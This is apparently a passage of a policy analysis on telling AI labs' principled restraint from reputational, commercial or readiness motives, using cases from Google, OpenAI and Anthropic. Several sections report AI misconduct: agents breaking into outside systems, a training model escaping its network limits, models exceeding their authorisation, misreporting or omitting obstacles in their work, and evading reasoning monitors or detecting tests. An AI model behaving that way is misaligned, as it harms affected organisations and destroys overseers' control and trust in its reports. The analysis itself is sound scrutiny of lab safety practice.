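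A lab acting on principle and a lab protecting its reputation behave differently when the next offer is worth more than the reputation, or when nobody would find out. Quiet refusals are therefore better evidence of principle than famous ones that cost the same, since a lab gains no reputation from a refusal it tells nobody about. They are also hard to find, because labs don't publicize them. Amodei's offers to help the department replace Claude come fairly close to being quiet, because he made some of them in emails to officials that became public only through the lawsuit.

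## Comparing what the lab did when circumstances changed

Quiet refusals are hard to find, but outsiders can often see how a lab's conduct changes when its situation does. They can't observe counterfactual conduct, meaning what the lab would have done without the commitment, but they can estimate it by comparing the lab's conduct in different situations. Every such comparison has confounders, which are other differences between the two cases that could explain the result.

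### Three comparisons

An observer can follow one lab as the pressure on it changes but its commitment stays the same. Suppose Tern gives its outside team the full thirty days to test a model while it leads the market, but only five once a competitor launches a better one. The commitment didn't change, so it probably wasn't what kept the tests long. But other things change along with the pressure. The public gets used to a product's faults, and testers find faster methods, so five days in the second year might catch as much as thirty did in the first.

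Another approach is to compare labs that face the same choice, some with the commitment and some without. But labs choose their own commitments. Cautious managers are more likely both to write a rule and to hold a model back, so the rule may show which labs are cautious without affecting what they do. Labs also differ in how much a mistake would harm them, and they copy each other. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a review for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that have adopted frameworks like Anthropic's since 2023, which leaves few large labs without one.

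Economists often combine these two comparisons in a method called difference in differences. Suppose that during a price war, Tern cuts its average testing time from 40 days to 25, while a competitor with no rule cuts its time from 40 days to 10. The estimated effect of Tern's rule is the difference between the two cuts, 15 days. This estimate assumes that without the rule Tern would have reacted to the price war just as its competitor did, which is hard to check with only two firms.

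The remaining comparison uses decisions that the commitment doesn't cover. If a lab is just as careful about dangers its policy leaves out, the policy probably isn't the reason for its care. Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos Preview is evidence of this kind, because no threshold required it. One confounder is that labs write rules about the dangers they fear most, and would probably take more care over those anyway. Another is that a rule can affect areas it doesn't mention, either because staff trained for it also work on them or because it draws staff away from them.

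In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Holden Karnofsky, who led that year's rewrite of Anthropic's RSP, says he believes the company's defences against jailbreaks on chemical and biological weapons are stronger than they would have been without something like the RSP, because the policy gave many departments a common goal. The policy also drew effort towards protecting the model's weights (its trained parameters) from theft, and Karnofsky worries that Anthropic underinvested in duller security work as a result. If he is right, this uneven effort suggests that the policy changed what people did, but comparing covered and uncovered areas would overstate the benefit, since some of the gain in covered areas came from effort taken away from uncovered ones.

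### Google before and after ChatGPT

Google's unreleased chatbots suit the first comparison because the company's AI Principles stayed the same while its competitive position changed almost overnight.

In January 2020 Google announced Meena, a chatbot that could talk about almost anything. It decided not to release even a public demo, citing unsolved problems of safety and bias. In May 2021 it announced a successor, LaMDA, and again made no general release. When OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, Google had kept its chatbots from the general public for 34 months. Google announced Bard 68 days later, on 6 February 2023, and opened it to users in the United States and Britain in March.

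Google could have released Meena in 2020 without clearly breaking the Principles, so at most they allowed it to wait. They committed the company to test for safety and avoid unfair bias, but set no standard that a chatbot had to meet. Their ban on technology likely to cause overall harm left Google to weigh the harms against the benefits.

Two weeks after ChatGPT appeared, Google's staff asked at a company-wide meeting whether the company had missed an opportunity. Jeff Dean, Google's head of AI, answered that the company had much more "reputational risk" in giving people wrong information and was therefore moving "more conservatively than a small startup" (CNBC, quoted in Slashdot's *Google Execs Warn Company's Reputation Could Suffer If It Moves Too Fast*). The Verge (2022) emphasised another part of the answer, that chatbots were too immature for users because they made things up and could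 be biased or toxic.

Both reasons were probably true. Dean's remark about reputation is more useful evidence because it is less flattering than concern for users and he made it to colleagues, though he must have known it could reach the press.

*Google calls in help from Larry Page and Sergey Brin*, a January 2023 New York Times report republished by Deccan Herald, reports that Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, declared a "code red" after ChatGPT's debut. Less than two weeks after the debut, a panel of senior executives met to review the company's plans. Google intended to present more than 20 new products in 2023. A slide presentation that the newspaper saw made accuracy and safety priorities for a chatbot in Google's search engine. It set a "lower bar" for other products, where Google would try to curb hate, danger and misinformation instead of preventing them. The presentation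 listed copyright, privacy and antitrust as the technology's main risks.

*Google will recalibrate the risk of releasing AI*, a forum post, quotes another passage from the Times, which reported that Google would "recalibrate" the level of risk it was willing to take. Google had set up a "Green Lane" that pushed the employees who check products for fairness and ethics to approve them faster, and it would find ways for development teams to review their own work.

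### Why reputation fits better than principle

If the Principles had been holding the chatbots back, we would expect Google to have solved the problems it cited in 2020 before releasing one. There is little sign that it had. Bard ran on a small version of LaMDA, which Google had announced 20 months earlier. Google's own advertisement for Bard contained a mistake about the James Webb Space Telescope, and its parent, Alphabet, lost about $100 billion in market value in a day. Bloomberg reported in April 2023 that an AI governance manager had overruled members of her team who thought Bard was not ready and could cause harm. She replied that she had raised the risks with senior executives, who approved a limited, experimental launch.

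Fear for its reputation explains the timing much better. Before ChatGPT, a chatbot that invented facts would have embarrassed Google in a new way, because people trusted the company to find correct answers. By February 2023, millions of people were using a chatbot with the same fault, so an error would have hurt Google's reputation less. Google had also begun to look behind for not having a chatbot. Wrong answers would have embarrassed Google whether or not it had published any principles, so reputation counts as a rival explanation.

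Commercial self-interest would produce nearly the same timing. Google's search business was worth $149 billion, much of it from advertisements beside links, and a chatbot that answers the question directly could undercut it. Once a competitor threatened that business anyway, holding back no longer protected it. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind who had left Google, said in *Google shared AI knowledge with the world until ChatGPT caught up* that the company had been unwilling to undermine its existing revenue, rather than cautious.

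Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, two of the researchers behind Meena, left Google in 2021 and founded the chatbot company Character.AI. Shazeer later told an interviewer that large companies face too much brand risk to launch anything fun. He, De Freitas and Suleyman all later ran companies that competed with Google's chatbots, so they had reason to portray Google as timid or greedy. The Wall Street Journal's March 2023 account of Shazeer and De Freitas's departure gives that portrayal less support. It reported that the two had asked to show the chatbot to outsiders and that executives refused more than once, saying it did not meet Google's standards for safety and fairness.

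Comparing Google with other companies somewhat supports the commercial explanation. Meta let Americans talk to its chatbot BlenderBot 3 in August 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT in November, and Microsoft began testing a chatbot in its Bing search engine the day after Google announced Bard. All four companies had published principles for responsible AI, but Google earned far more from search than the others. Four companies are a small sample, and they differed in many other ways.

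### The case for the Principles

In August 2022, before ChatGPT was released, Google started letting small groups of Americans try LaMDA in an app called AI Test Kitchen, which limited them to narrow exercises such as a conversation about dogs. The Principles recommend this kind of testing in constrained settings. The trial also counts against a purely reputational motive. Two months earlier, a Google engineer had made headlines around the world by claiming that LaMDA was sentient, and a company that cared only about avoiding embarrassment might have cancelled the app.

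The plans that Google executives reviewed in December included a third version of AI Test Kitchen, due in May 2023. Some of these plans probably predate ChatGPT, so they give a rough idea of what Google would have done without it: keep adding to a small experimental app. On this view, competition from ChatGPT made Google skip some steps in a process it had already begun.

Google's models had also improved. LaMDA was about fifty times larger than Meena, and Google had trained it further to avoid unsafe answers. LatestLY's *Sundar Pichai defends Google's AI strategy* reports that Pichai later defended the rapid rollout as a necessary adjustment once the technology was good enough for the company to be comfortable releasing it. Better models could explain why Google was readier in 2022 than in 2020, but not why it became ready within ten weeks of ChatGPT's release. Google also seems to have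 launched Bard before settling what it was for. In *Google execs tell employees in testy all-hands meeting*, Elias (2023) describes executives in March moving away from presenting it as a search product, without giving specific uses.

The Green Lane is the best evidence that the Principles had an effect. Google wouldn't have needed a fast track around a review that never delayed anything, so the staff who checked products for fairness and ethics were presumably slowing them down. LaMDA's developers also based their measure of safety on the Principles. PYMNTS reports that Pichai said in June 2023 that Google had been cautious and had "good structures around responsible AI". He was defending his company after the fact, but he was probably right about the structures.

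The Principles therefore seem to have contributed to the delay through the people who applied them. But they were not sufficient, because Google sped up the reviews as soon as waiting became expensive, without having to change the text. They probably weren't necessary either, since Google had so much to lose in search that it had other reasons to wait.

### OpenAI's adjustment clause

A lab can also change the text itself, in which case an observer has to compare its conduct under two different rules.

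When Google's plan to "recalibrate" the risk it would accept became public, Altman wrote that the word obviously meant "increase". He promised that OpenAI would "continually decrease" the risk it was comfortable taking as its models became more powerful. He made no exception for competitors' actions, but in April 2025 OpenAI added one to its Preparedness Framework, writing that "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

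OpenAI's reasoning concerns marginal risk, the danger that a model adds to what already exists. If a criminal can get help from a competitor's unprotected model, OpenAI's safeguards prevent less harm. OpenAI also attached conditions to the clause. It would first confirm that the risks had really changed, say publicly that it was making an adjustment, and conclude that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's.

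The obvious objections are that the most careless developer then influences everyone's standards and that OpenAI itself decides whether the conditions hold. Williams and Freund similarly argue, about a comparable exception in Anthropic's older policy, that a company that can relax its rules when the added risk is small has an incentive to argue that it is small.

The timing also looks suspicious. In February 2025 OpenAI wrote that its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats, which would put them in the framework's High category. Two months later it loosened the rules for that category. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, accused the company of quietly reducing its safety commitments, but he was objecting to a different change in the same document, which narrowed the testing of customised models.

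In July 2025 OpenAI treated a new product, ChatGPT agent, as High capability in biology and switched on the safeguards its framework required, which counts in its favour. But this was an easy test of the clause that lets OpenAI relax its safeguards in response to competitors, because Anthropic, its best-known competitor, had introduced comparable protections two months earlier. A harder test would come if a competitor released a popular model with few protections. OpenAI has promised to announce any adjustment, which would help outsiders see what it did.

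### Anthropic's rewrite

Anthropic's older RSP also had an exception for competitors, which Williams and Freund trace through its versions. In 2023 the exception covered only an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. In 2024 Anthropic widened it to any competitor that was passing one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. The pledge to pause was therefore never unconditional, though Karnofsky concedes that Anthropic let people think it was.

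In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the general pledge and kept a duty to delay only in limited circumstances that depend on its competitors. Its main argument was that if a careful company stops while others continue, it only lets careless companies take the lead. Anthropic conceded that this situation "has not yet arisen" but thought it likely enough to prepare for. Its practical reason was that the evidence of risk had become ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but it couldn't show that the risk was high either. Anthropic had expected that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act, but the ambiguity made them hard to persuade.

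Karnofsky puts more weight on the effects inside the company. Some of the old requirements implied security against state-backed thieves. He saw no way to achieve that in time without pausing development, perhaps for years, or slowing it about as much. Declaring that a model had crossed the relevant threshold could therefore have been extremely damaging to Anthropic. He describes "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the relevant abilities, though he doesn't think the company made unreasonable judgements.

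This admission should count against Anthropic. It also makes it harder to compare how a lab behaves under strict and loose rules. A lab can comply with a strict rule by holding back a dangerous model or by persuading itself that the model isn't dangerous, and the public record looks much the same either way.

The rewrite was the largest of several changes that Anthropic made as its requirements came close to costing it something.

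| Original requirement | Change | How close it was to binding |
|---|---|---|
| Test models every three months | Every six months, from October 2024 | The latest tests had finished three days late |
| Define the tests for the next safety level before building models at the current one | Dropped in March 2025 | Anthropic switched on ASL-3 protections in May 2025 |
| Protect ASL-3 models from most insiders | Sophisticated insiders excluded on 14 May 2025 | Anthropic released Opus 4 that month |
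| Explain how it has reduced the risk of misaligned models, once a model can do an entry-level researcher's job | Threshold raised and duty dropped in February 2026 | Two weeks earlier, Anthropic wrote that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" |
| Pause if safeguards fall behind | Dropped in February 2026, apart from the limited cases | Leaders saw a reasonable chance of crossing the relevant thresholds within two years |

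We would expect this pattern if Anthropic gives way whenever a promise starts to work against its interests. But as with the footnote on insiders, the drafters may have found faults in the rules only when they had to apply them, and we can't tell from the timing alone which explanation is right.

The drafting history helps a little in judging motive. Karnofsky began pushing for the new version in February 2025, a year before it took effect, so he wasn't reacting to a particular model or to the Pentagon, although Hegseth delivered his ultimatum on the day it took effect. Anthropic had also added stricter elements, including new thresholds for AI research and for help to state weapons programmes. However, Karnofsky explains that he didn't want to wait until the last possible moment, partly because it "could be relatively soon".

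The case of Mythos Preview, six weeks later, suggests how much the change mattered. Read literally, the new policy's threshold for new weapons covered the model, but crossing it only required Anthropic to extend existing protections. Under the old policy, by Karnofsky's account, declaring that a model had crossed the nearest equivalent threshold would have required a unilateral pause or slowdown. The thresholds were worded differently, and Anthropic would probably have argued that Mythos Preview fell short of the old one too. But under the old policy, whether Anthropic could keep developing and selling its best models would have depended on that argument.

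### What the critics say

Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, called the rewrite "a strategic announcement to show that they're open for business". She thinks Anthropic dropped a "veneer of safety" that no longer served its interests. Her account fits Anthropic's statement to Business Insider, quoted by Firstpost, in which the company attributed the decision to "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. It fits the timing less well, because Anthropic could have kept the promise and its reputational benefit until a model crossed a threshold.

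thezvi agrees that Anthropic has largely given up on hard commitments but thinks it better to break a promise openly than to do so silently, or to change the policy just before a release. Williams and Freund arrived at a similar view after a first reaction that was "rather negative". They note that Anthropic didn't lower any protection already in place, and had probably never been likely to pause. They still expect a cost. Releasing a dangerous model in breach of a public pledge would have caused a scandal, whereas publishing a report that admits the danger and justifies the release will not. They also suggest promises that Anthropic could have made cheaply by itself, such as a minimum budget for safety work or a vote by the board before it releases models above a certain ability.

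Karnofsky doesn't believe that any leading AI company would slow down significantly because of such a policy. If he is right about Anthropic, the pledge to pause was never enough to cause a pause. The RSP still caused some restraint, but of a less burdensome kind. Anthropic says it put the ASL-3 safeguards in place "at reasonable costs to the operation of the company". The company kept the rules it could manage and rewrote the ones it expected to be ruinous, so its compliance up to 2026 is weak evidence of how it would treat a rule whose burden fell in between.

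Anthropic replaced the pledge with public goals that it does not regard as binding. One was to build an internal system that finds jailbreaks at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to look for them. Anthropic reported in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) that it met this goal in October, almost three months before the target date. But Anthropic assessed its own work and had chosen goals it thought achievable, so finishing early doesn't show that it would keep to a non-binding goal that conflicted with a launch.

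### A pause without the pledge

On 30 November 2026, nine months after dropping the pledge, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Anthropic also moved the start of training for its next model from November to January. It would use the extra six weeks to move technical staff to safety and security work and to build computing systems that better protect its models from theft. It also introduced a 14-day wait before using a newly trained model for research on later ones.

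Amodei announced these steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He said that the six-week delay was proactive and that no safety or security risk had prompted it, so no threshold in the RSP seems to have required it. Anthropic also acted alone, although Mowshowitz had read its stock market filing a month earlier as a refusal to slow development unless the rest of the industry did too.

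Anthropic's withholding of Mythos Preview also came after the rewrite, but this doesn't show that dropping the pledge made the company more cautious, because other circumstances had changed too. By 2026 its models were far more dangerous, and in the summer AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. Anthropic held back without the pledge, so the pledge was not necessary for this kind of restraint. It may still be necessary for a pause as long as the one Karnofsky feared.

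Reputation could also explain the November decision. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, notes that Anthropic faced growing criticism from AI safety advocates, once its closest allies by its own account, and that its shares jumped on the news. Amodei called the delays costly, and the jump doesn't prove him wrong, because managers at a newly listed company could reasonably have feared a fall. He also claimed that Anthropic had often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi answers that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing at a short-term cost, sometimes doesn't, and at other times is forced to by circumstances.

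Anthropic fixed the length of the training delay in advance. If the new security systems are late and training starts in January anyway, the delay was tied to the date. If Anthropic waits until the systems work, with investors watching, that would be better evidence of principle than the announcement was.

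## Telling a safety decision from an unfinished or faulty product

Readiness is the hardest rival explanation to rule out, because a lab that finds a serious fault in a model will usually delay its release whether or not anyone there cares about safety. The two motives can still be told apart when a danger doesn't make the product worse for ordinary customers. A model that can explain how to make a nerve agent still works well for someone who wants help with a spreadsheet, so Tern's sales staff had no reason of their own to hold T4 back.

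The motives are much harder to tell apart with agents, which are models that carry out long tasks by themselves using software tools. Suppose Tern builds T5, an agent that handles a company's accounts. In tests, T5 sometimes pays invoices that nobody asked it to pay, then reports that it only checked them. A safety researcher would call this behaviour misaligned and a finance director would call it a fault, so Tern would hold T5 back even if it had never written a safety policy.

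In September 2026, OpenAI shelved a model for faults of this kind. It had announced a pause in training the month before and was in the middle of another one. It released a successor in November.

### Questions that still separate them

A safety decision is easier to identify if the lab had a written standard before it saw the results. Suppose Tern had published a rule that no agent may exceed its instructions more than once in 10,000 tasks, and T5 did so 30 times. Tern could not easily claim that the limit was different. A list of tests without a pass mark is much weaker evidence, since managers can decide afterwards what counts as good enough.

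It also matters whether the fault would have put customers off. They notice within a day if an agent is slow or gives up early. They may take months to notice that it leaves its failures out of its reports, and until then they may prefer it because it seems to succeed more often. They will probably never notice that the lab trained it on badly isolated computers. Readiness therefore explains a delay over slow answers well, a delay over dishonest reports partly, and a delay over training security hardly at all.

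An observer can also look at what had to change before work resumed. If Tern restarts its training run once it has rebuilt its security, without having improved the model, the model's quality wasn't the obstacle.

The last question is whether the next release met the same standard. A failure is more informative than a pass, which proves little because a model that obeys instructions also sells better. If Tern shelves T5 for making false reports and ships T6 with the same fault two months later, either its standard was flexible or Tern had another reason to hold T5 back.

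### The August pause

On 18 August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for its latest models intended for release. This kind of training rewards a model for doing tasks well. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the company used the time to strengthen its research environments, test them with attacks, and expand its monitoring. OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold while it used smaller runs to gather evidence about how the models behaved.

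Shortly before, in July, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems, and on 7 August the company had concluded that Astra, an unreleased model, might have reached the Critical level for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework. Press accounts differ on which mattered more. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, ties the slowdown to the escape of an unreleased model, while Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, ties the rewriting of the framework to Astra's abilities. OpenAI said the changes were not solely a response to Hugging Face, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

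An unfinished product is a poor explanation for this pause. Paying ChatGPT users can't tell how well OpenAI isolates the computers on which it trains the next model, and better isolation wouldn't have made Astra write better code. The new monitoring also raised OpenAI's costs, adding an estimated 20% to the computing power needed to run the models being watched. A chip shortage is a slightly better explanation, since a pause in training frees chips for serving customers and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. But OpenAI could have moved chips from one job to another without rebuilding its security.

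The pause also had a condition for ending, at least for the work that remained suspended. Amelia Glaese, a vice president of research at OpenAI, said in Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* that staff would be unable to proceed for "as long as it takes" to bring training runs up to the new requirements.

A written commitment was relevant here. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines a model as Critical in cybersecurity if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. OpenAI must "halt further development" of such a model until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. A model that OpenAI expects to reach that level also needs extra safeguards during development. OpenAI had written that it expected to update the framework before any of its models became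 Critical, and it was still working on that update in August.

OpenAI had said only that Astra "may" be Critical, so on one reading the text required extra safeguards, which the company added. On a stricter reading, it required a complete halt. Some Astra training and evaluation continued in August, in environments that already met the new security rules. OpenAI could argue that those rules were the Critical standard it had promised to specify. A critic could answer that a company shouldn't write the standard and resume work under it in the same few weeks.

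The Hugging Face breach makes it hard to credit the framework with the whole pause. A company whose agents had just attacked another firm would probably have suspended some training whatever its policy. The framework probably did shape the restraint, and its effect is easier to see in where the controls applied. Help Net Security reports that the strictest controls applied to Astra and to other cyber-related work, and that OpenAI extended its monitoring to every use of Astra with tools after its finding of 7 August. Without a threshold to measure Astra against, OpenAI might have treated all its large models alike.

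### Eleven days in September

On 20 September a model in training got past the limits on its network access and reached a public chatbot service. Beijing Business Today (2026), summarising the document OpenAI published five days later, reports that the company's monitoring raised an alarm within 15 minutes and that human reviewers received it three minutes later. Although OpenAI considered the incident less serious than earlier ones, it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models, and stopped using them with tools. ChatGPT and the developer service carried on as usual.

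unwire.hk's *Anthropic、OpenAI 開發中模型 實力太強難以控制 員工憂無法安全推出* (2026) gives the dates of the halt as 20 September to 1 October, from OpenAI's later account. Bloomberg (2026) wrote on 17 November that OpenAI had "only recently" resumed training. Either the reporter used the phrase loosely, or some of the work stayed suspended for longer than eleven days.

OpenAI, too, already had a rule in place. It had announced in August that staff were expected to pause the affected activity if they could not show within 30 minutes that a serious alert was a false alarm. That rule seems to cover the September incident, and it would explain why OpenAI stopped the affected training run. But the rule didn't require stopping unaffected runs, so OpenAI chose to go beyond it, much as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview.

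OpenAI's conditions for restarting were mostly about security. It added controls in two separate layers and now keeps its frontier training environments off the live internet, which probably made it harder to train models that search the web. It also abandoned the affected run, although the rewards in that run already penalised escapes of this kind, and planned a new one with further measures to keep the model to its task. Abandoning the run could have been a safety decision or a product decision, because a model that escapes its training environment is dangerous and customers wouldn't want it on their networks.

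In an essay published on 30 November, OpenAI said that the September pause came at a "real competitive cost", according to Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*. The essay argues for shared standards so that careful labs no longer lose ground to others, which gives OpenAI a reason to stress how much its caution has set it back. The claim is still plausible, since eleven days without training matter to a lab that releases a new model every month or two.

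Press attention doesn't explain why the halt began, because by OpenAI's account it started on the day of the incident, before anyone outside the company knew. But OpenAI was already under scrutiny for the July breach and must have expected a second incident to become public eventually. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* linked the halt to other embarrassing episodes from the summer and noted that it was the second in three months.

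### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

The Wall Street Journal reported on 28 September, while the halt was still on, that OpenAI had called off the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which was due to power ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex and to handle harder tasks with less human help. According to Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, the model had improved on "laziness" but "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its scope and authorisation, or on how it described its work to the user (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests*). The Journal reported that the model was more deceptive than GPT-6 Astra and sometimes described its actions inaccurately.

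These are T5's faults, and most of them would have put customers off. A law firm can't use an assistant that alters documents it was only supposed to read. A commercially minded manager might well have shelved 6.1 without thinking about safety.

But customers might have been slow to object to some of it. They would have noticed at once that the model was less lazy, and an agent that overstates its success can look impressive for a while. If OpenAI had cared only about the first few weeks of sales, it might have shipped the model in time for its upcoming developer conference. The decision therefore suggests that OpenAI cared about something beyond first impressions, which could have been safety or simply the goodwill of business customers over a year or two.

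Jain's phrase "the bar" implies a standard, but she gave no pass mark. The tests weren't new. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on 3 September, already had sections on obeying restrictions and on avoiding deceptive interactions with users, so OpenAI had not invented these concerns to excuse a late product. Outsiders can't establish how badly a model had to do on those tests before the company would withhold it.

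The Preparedness Framework probably did not require the decision. It covers severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. An assistant that misreports its work normally does far less harm. The framework could still have required the decision indirectly. OpenAI had placed GPT-6 Astra at the Critical level for cybersecurity, and 6.1 was presumably there too. Before releasing such a model, OpenAI must judge that its safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm, including harm the model might cause by acting on its own.

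Under the 2025 text, OpenAI can support that judgement by showing that the model reliably follows instructions, that it shows very few signs of deception, that people and other programs would catch it misbehaving, or that it lacks the access to do serious damage. GPT-6.1's faults would have weakened the first two arguments but not the others. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group then makes a recommendation, which the company's leadership can accept or reject. The framework may have given cautious staff a stronger case, but OpenAI could probably have released 6.1 without violating it. Jain didn't cite the framework in her explanation.

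If repairing 6.1 required more training, the September halt would have made an October launch difficult whatever the test results were. OpenAI has not given this as a reason, but the timing suggests it may have been one. Internal schedules from that week would show whether the launch was still feasible.

### GPT-6.2 Astra and the same faults

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, 50 days after the news about 6.1, together with a cheaper model, GPT-6.2 Sol. The fairest test of the September standard is what OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) reports about the two behaviours Jain had named. The blogger thezvi quotes the card's summary at length. The table compares those findings with the reasons for shelving 6.1.

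| Behaviour | GPT-6.1 Astra, shelved | GPT-6.2 Astra, released |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping to its scope and authorisation | Fell short of OpenAI's bar | Similar to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, especially those on agents' work |
| Reporting its own work | Fell short of OpenAI's bar; more deceptive than GPT-6 Astra, according to the Journal | More likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles |
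| Resisting jailbreaks | Not among the stated reasons | Weaker in some tests, after which OpenAI adjusted what the model refuses |
| Remaining open to monitoring | Not among the stated reasons | Better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors of its reasoning in some tests; more signs of knowing when it was being tested |

GPT-6.2 seems to have passed on scope. If GPT-6.1 was worse than GPT-6 Astra at keeping to its task and GPT-6.2 was about as good as Astra, OpenAI either fixed the problem or avoided it. But OpenAI released GPT-6.2 even though its reporting was still worse than Astra's in at least one way.

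That doesn't prove that OpenAI lowered its standard. Failing to mention an obstacle is less serious than falsely claiming to have done something, and 6.1 may have been far worse on both. The standard could also have applied to the overall result, which would make a small decline on one test acceptable. Without scores for 6.1, nobody outside the company can tell how much worse it was.

There is some evidence that OpenAI was looking harder for this fault than before. Its card for GPT-6 Astra lists tests of deception in coding and of what the model does with a broken search tool. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), a card published nine days after the shelving, lists a test called "Blocker Deception", as does the card for 6.2. "Blocker" is programmers' slang for an obstacle, so this is probably the test behind the admission in the table. A company that wanted to hide the fault wouldn't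 have published a test for it, and reporting a decline in the behaviour for which it had withheld a model weeks earlier hurt OpenAI.

Good results in these tests are also weaker evidence of safety if the model can detect that it is being tested. thezvi argues that similar scores for GPT-6.2 and its predecessor mean OpenAI is losing ground, because he expects evaluations to become more misleading as models improve. If he is right, GPT-6.2 could match its predecessor in the tests and still behave worse in use.

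By November, circumstances had become more favourable to release. Anthropic was days from its stock market debut, and OpenAI claimed that the new Astra beat Anthropic's best Fable model on a benchmark of professional work at a fraction of the cost. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* leads with professional documents, coding and lower costs. As we would expect if the motive was readiness, OpenAI withheld the model that customers would have distrusted and sold the next one when it was good enough to win business. However, safety staff with a demanding but flexible standard might have made the same two decisions.

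The framework would have applied to GPT-6.2 because of its other abilities. OpenAI rated it Critical in cybersecurity and High for biological and chemical risks. It was also the first model OpenAI released to the public at the High level for AI self-improvement, meaning that it can help substantially with AI research. Under the 2025 text, that level requires strong security against theft. OpenAI had been rewriting the framework since August, so judging whether it complied would require the version in force in November. OpenAI said it had applied its strongest safeguards yet and limited the versions that refuse fewer hacking requests to a small group of approved users. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Unlocks Cyber Power as Google Slashes AI Costs* is more sceptical, noting that two weeks earlier OpenAI had let only vetted security teams use its best hacking model, calling the risk too high for general release,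 and then sold models of comparable ability to the public. The refusals built into the public version partially answer this criticism, but the same card reports that the model had become easier to jailbreak before OpenAI adjusted them.

### The statement of 18 November

A day after the release, OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, a statement on how it contains and monitors models during research and internal use and after public release. It described the September halt and the decision on 6.1. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) reports that OpenAI now presented that decision as a delay to allow more time to meet its safety criteria. In September the company had planned to drop the 6.1 release and make its next models safer. The later account is accurate if GPT-6.2 is a repaired 6.1, but OpenAI gave it after a successful launch.

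The statement also describes safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough to proceed. According to ITHome, a Chinese technology site, OpenAI admits that requiring them throughout training will slow its releases. Slightly earlier, on the day the news about 6.1 broke, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which said that safety documentation "should be required" before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and said that a framework was still in preparation.

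Neither document can have caused the restraint of August and September, since both came afterwards. They will be more useful for judging what OpenAI does next. An outsider can check whether a future release comes with a safety case, and whether OpenAI holds a model back when the case is incomplete but the model is otherwise ready to sell. Some other promises are harder to check, such as a control system that can, within 35 seconds, stop research models from producing further output.

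### Breaches, investigators and investors

The Hugging Face breach is the strongest alternative explanation for the pauses in training. It gave OpenAI reasons to act that were unrelated to its framework, including fear of lawsuits, the embarrassment of another breach, and ordinary alarm. It explains the shelving of 6.1 less directly, although after July a model that exceeds its instructions was bound to be received less favorably than in the spring.

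Government pressure was building over the same months. Senator Josh Hawley had opened an inquiry into the breach by 11 September, according to Axios. On 30 September an official of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating several AI companies. Axios reported that this inquiry had begun before OpenAI disclosed the breach. OpenAI probably knew of the inquiry when it shelved 6.1, and it had a real motive to do so, because it would have been awkward to explain to the FTC why it had released a product that its own tests had shown to be deceptive. That motive can't fully explain the decision, because OpenAI was still under pressure in November when it released a model with a published weakness in reporting its work.

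California also sued that month. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the state's attorney general counted 80 incidents of "loss of control" and blamed a culture that put growth ahead of safety. OpenAI has since agreed to let four outside organisations examine its models and training, and linked the arrangement to its promises under a White House accord. A lawsuit like this makes any later act of caution harder to interpret, so observers should be slow to attribute this access to the company's own principles.

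OpenAI's finances gave it reasons both to launch and to cancel. In November it was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, and it had put off its stock market listing until 2027. Investors like new products, which makes a cancelled launch costly, but they also dislike scandals. The postponed listing may have made it easier to miss an October launch, or the summer's incidents may have made it harder to list. The cancellation doesn't look like a bid for investors' admiration, since the Journal reported it before OpenAI confirmed it.

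### Anthropic's pauses

Anthropic's restraint in the summer of 2026 resembles OpenAI's August pause. After reviewing more than 141,000 runs of its cybersecurity tests, Anthropic disclosed three in which its models had reached real systems outside the test. Beijing Business Today reports that it then moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability work, paused setting up some reinforcement-learning environments and suspended non-essential training.

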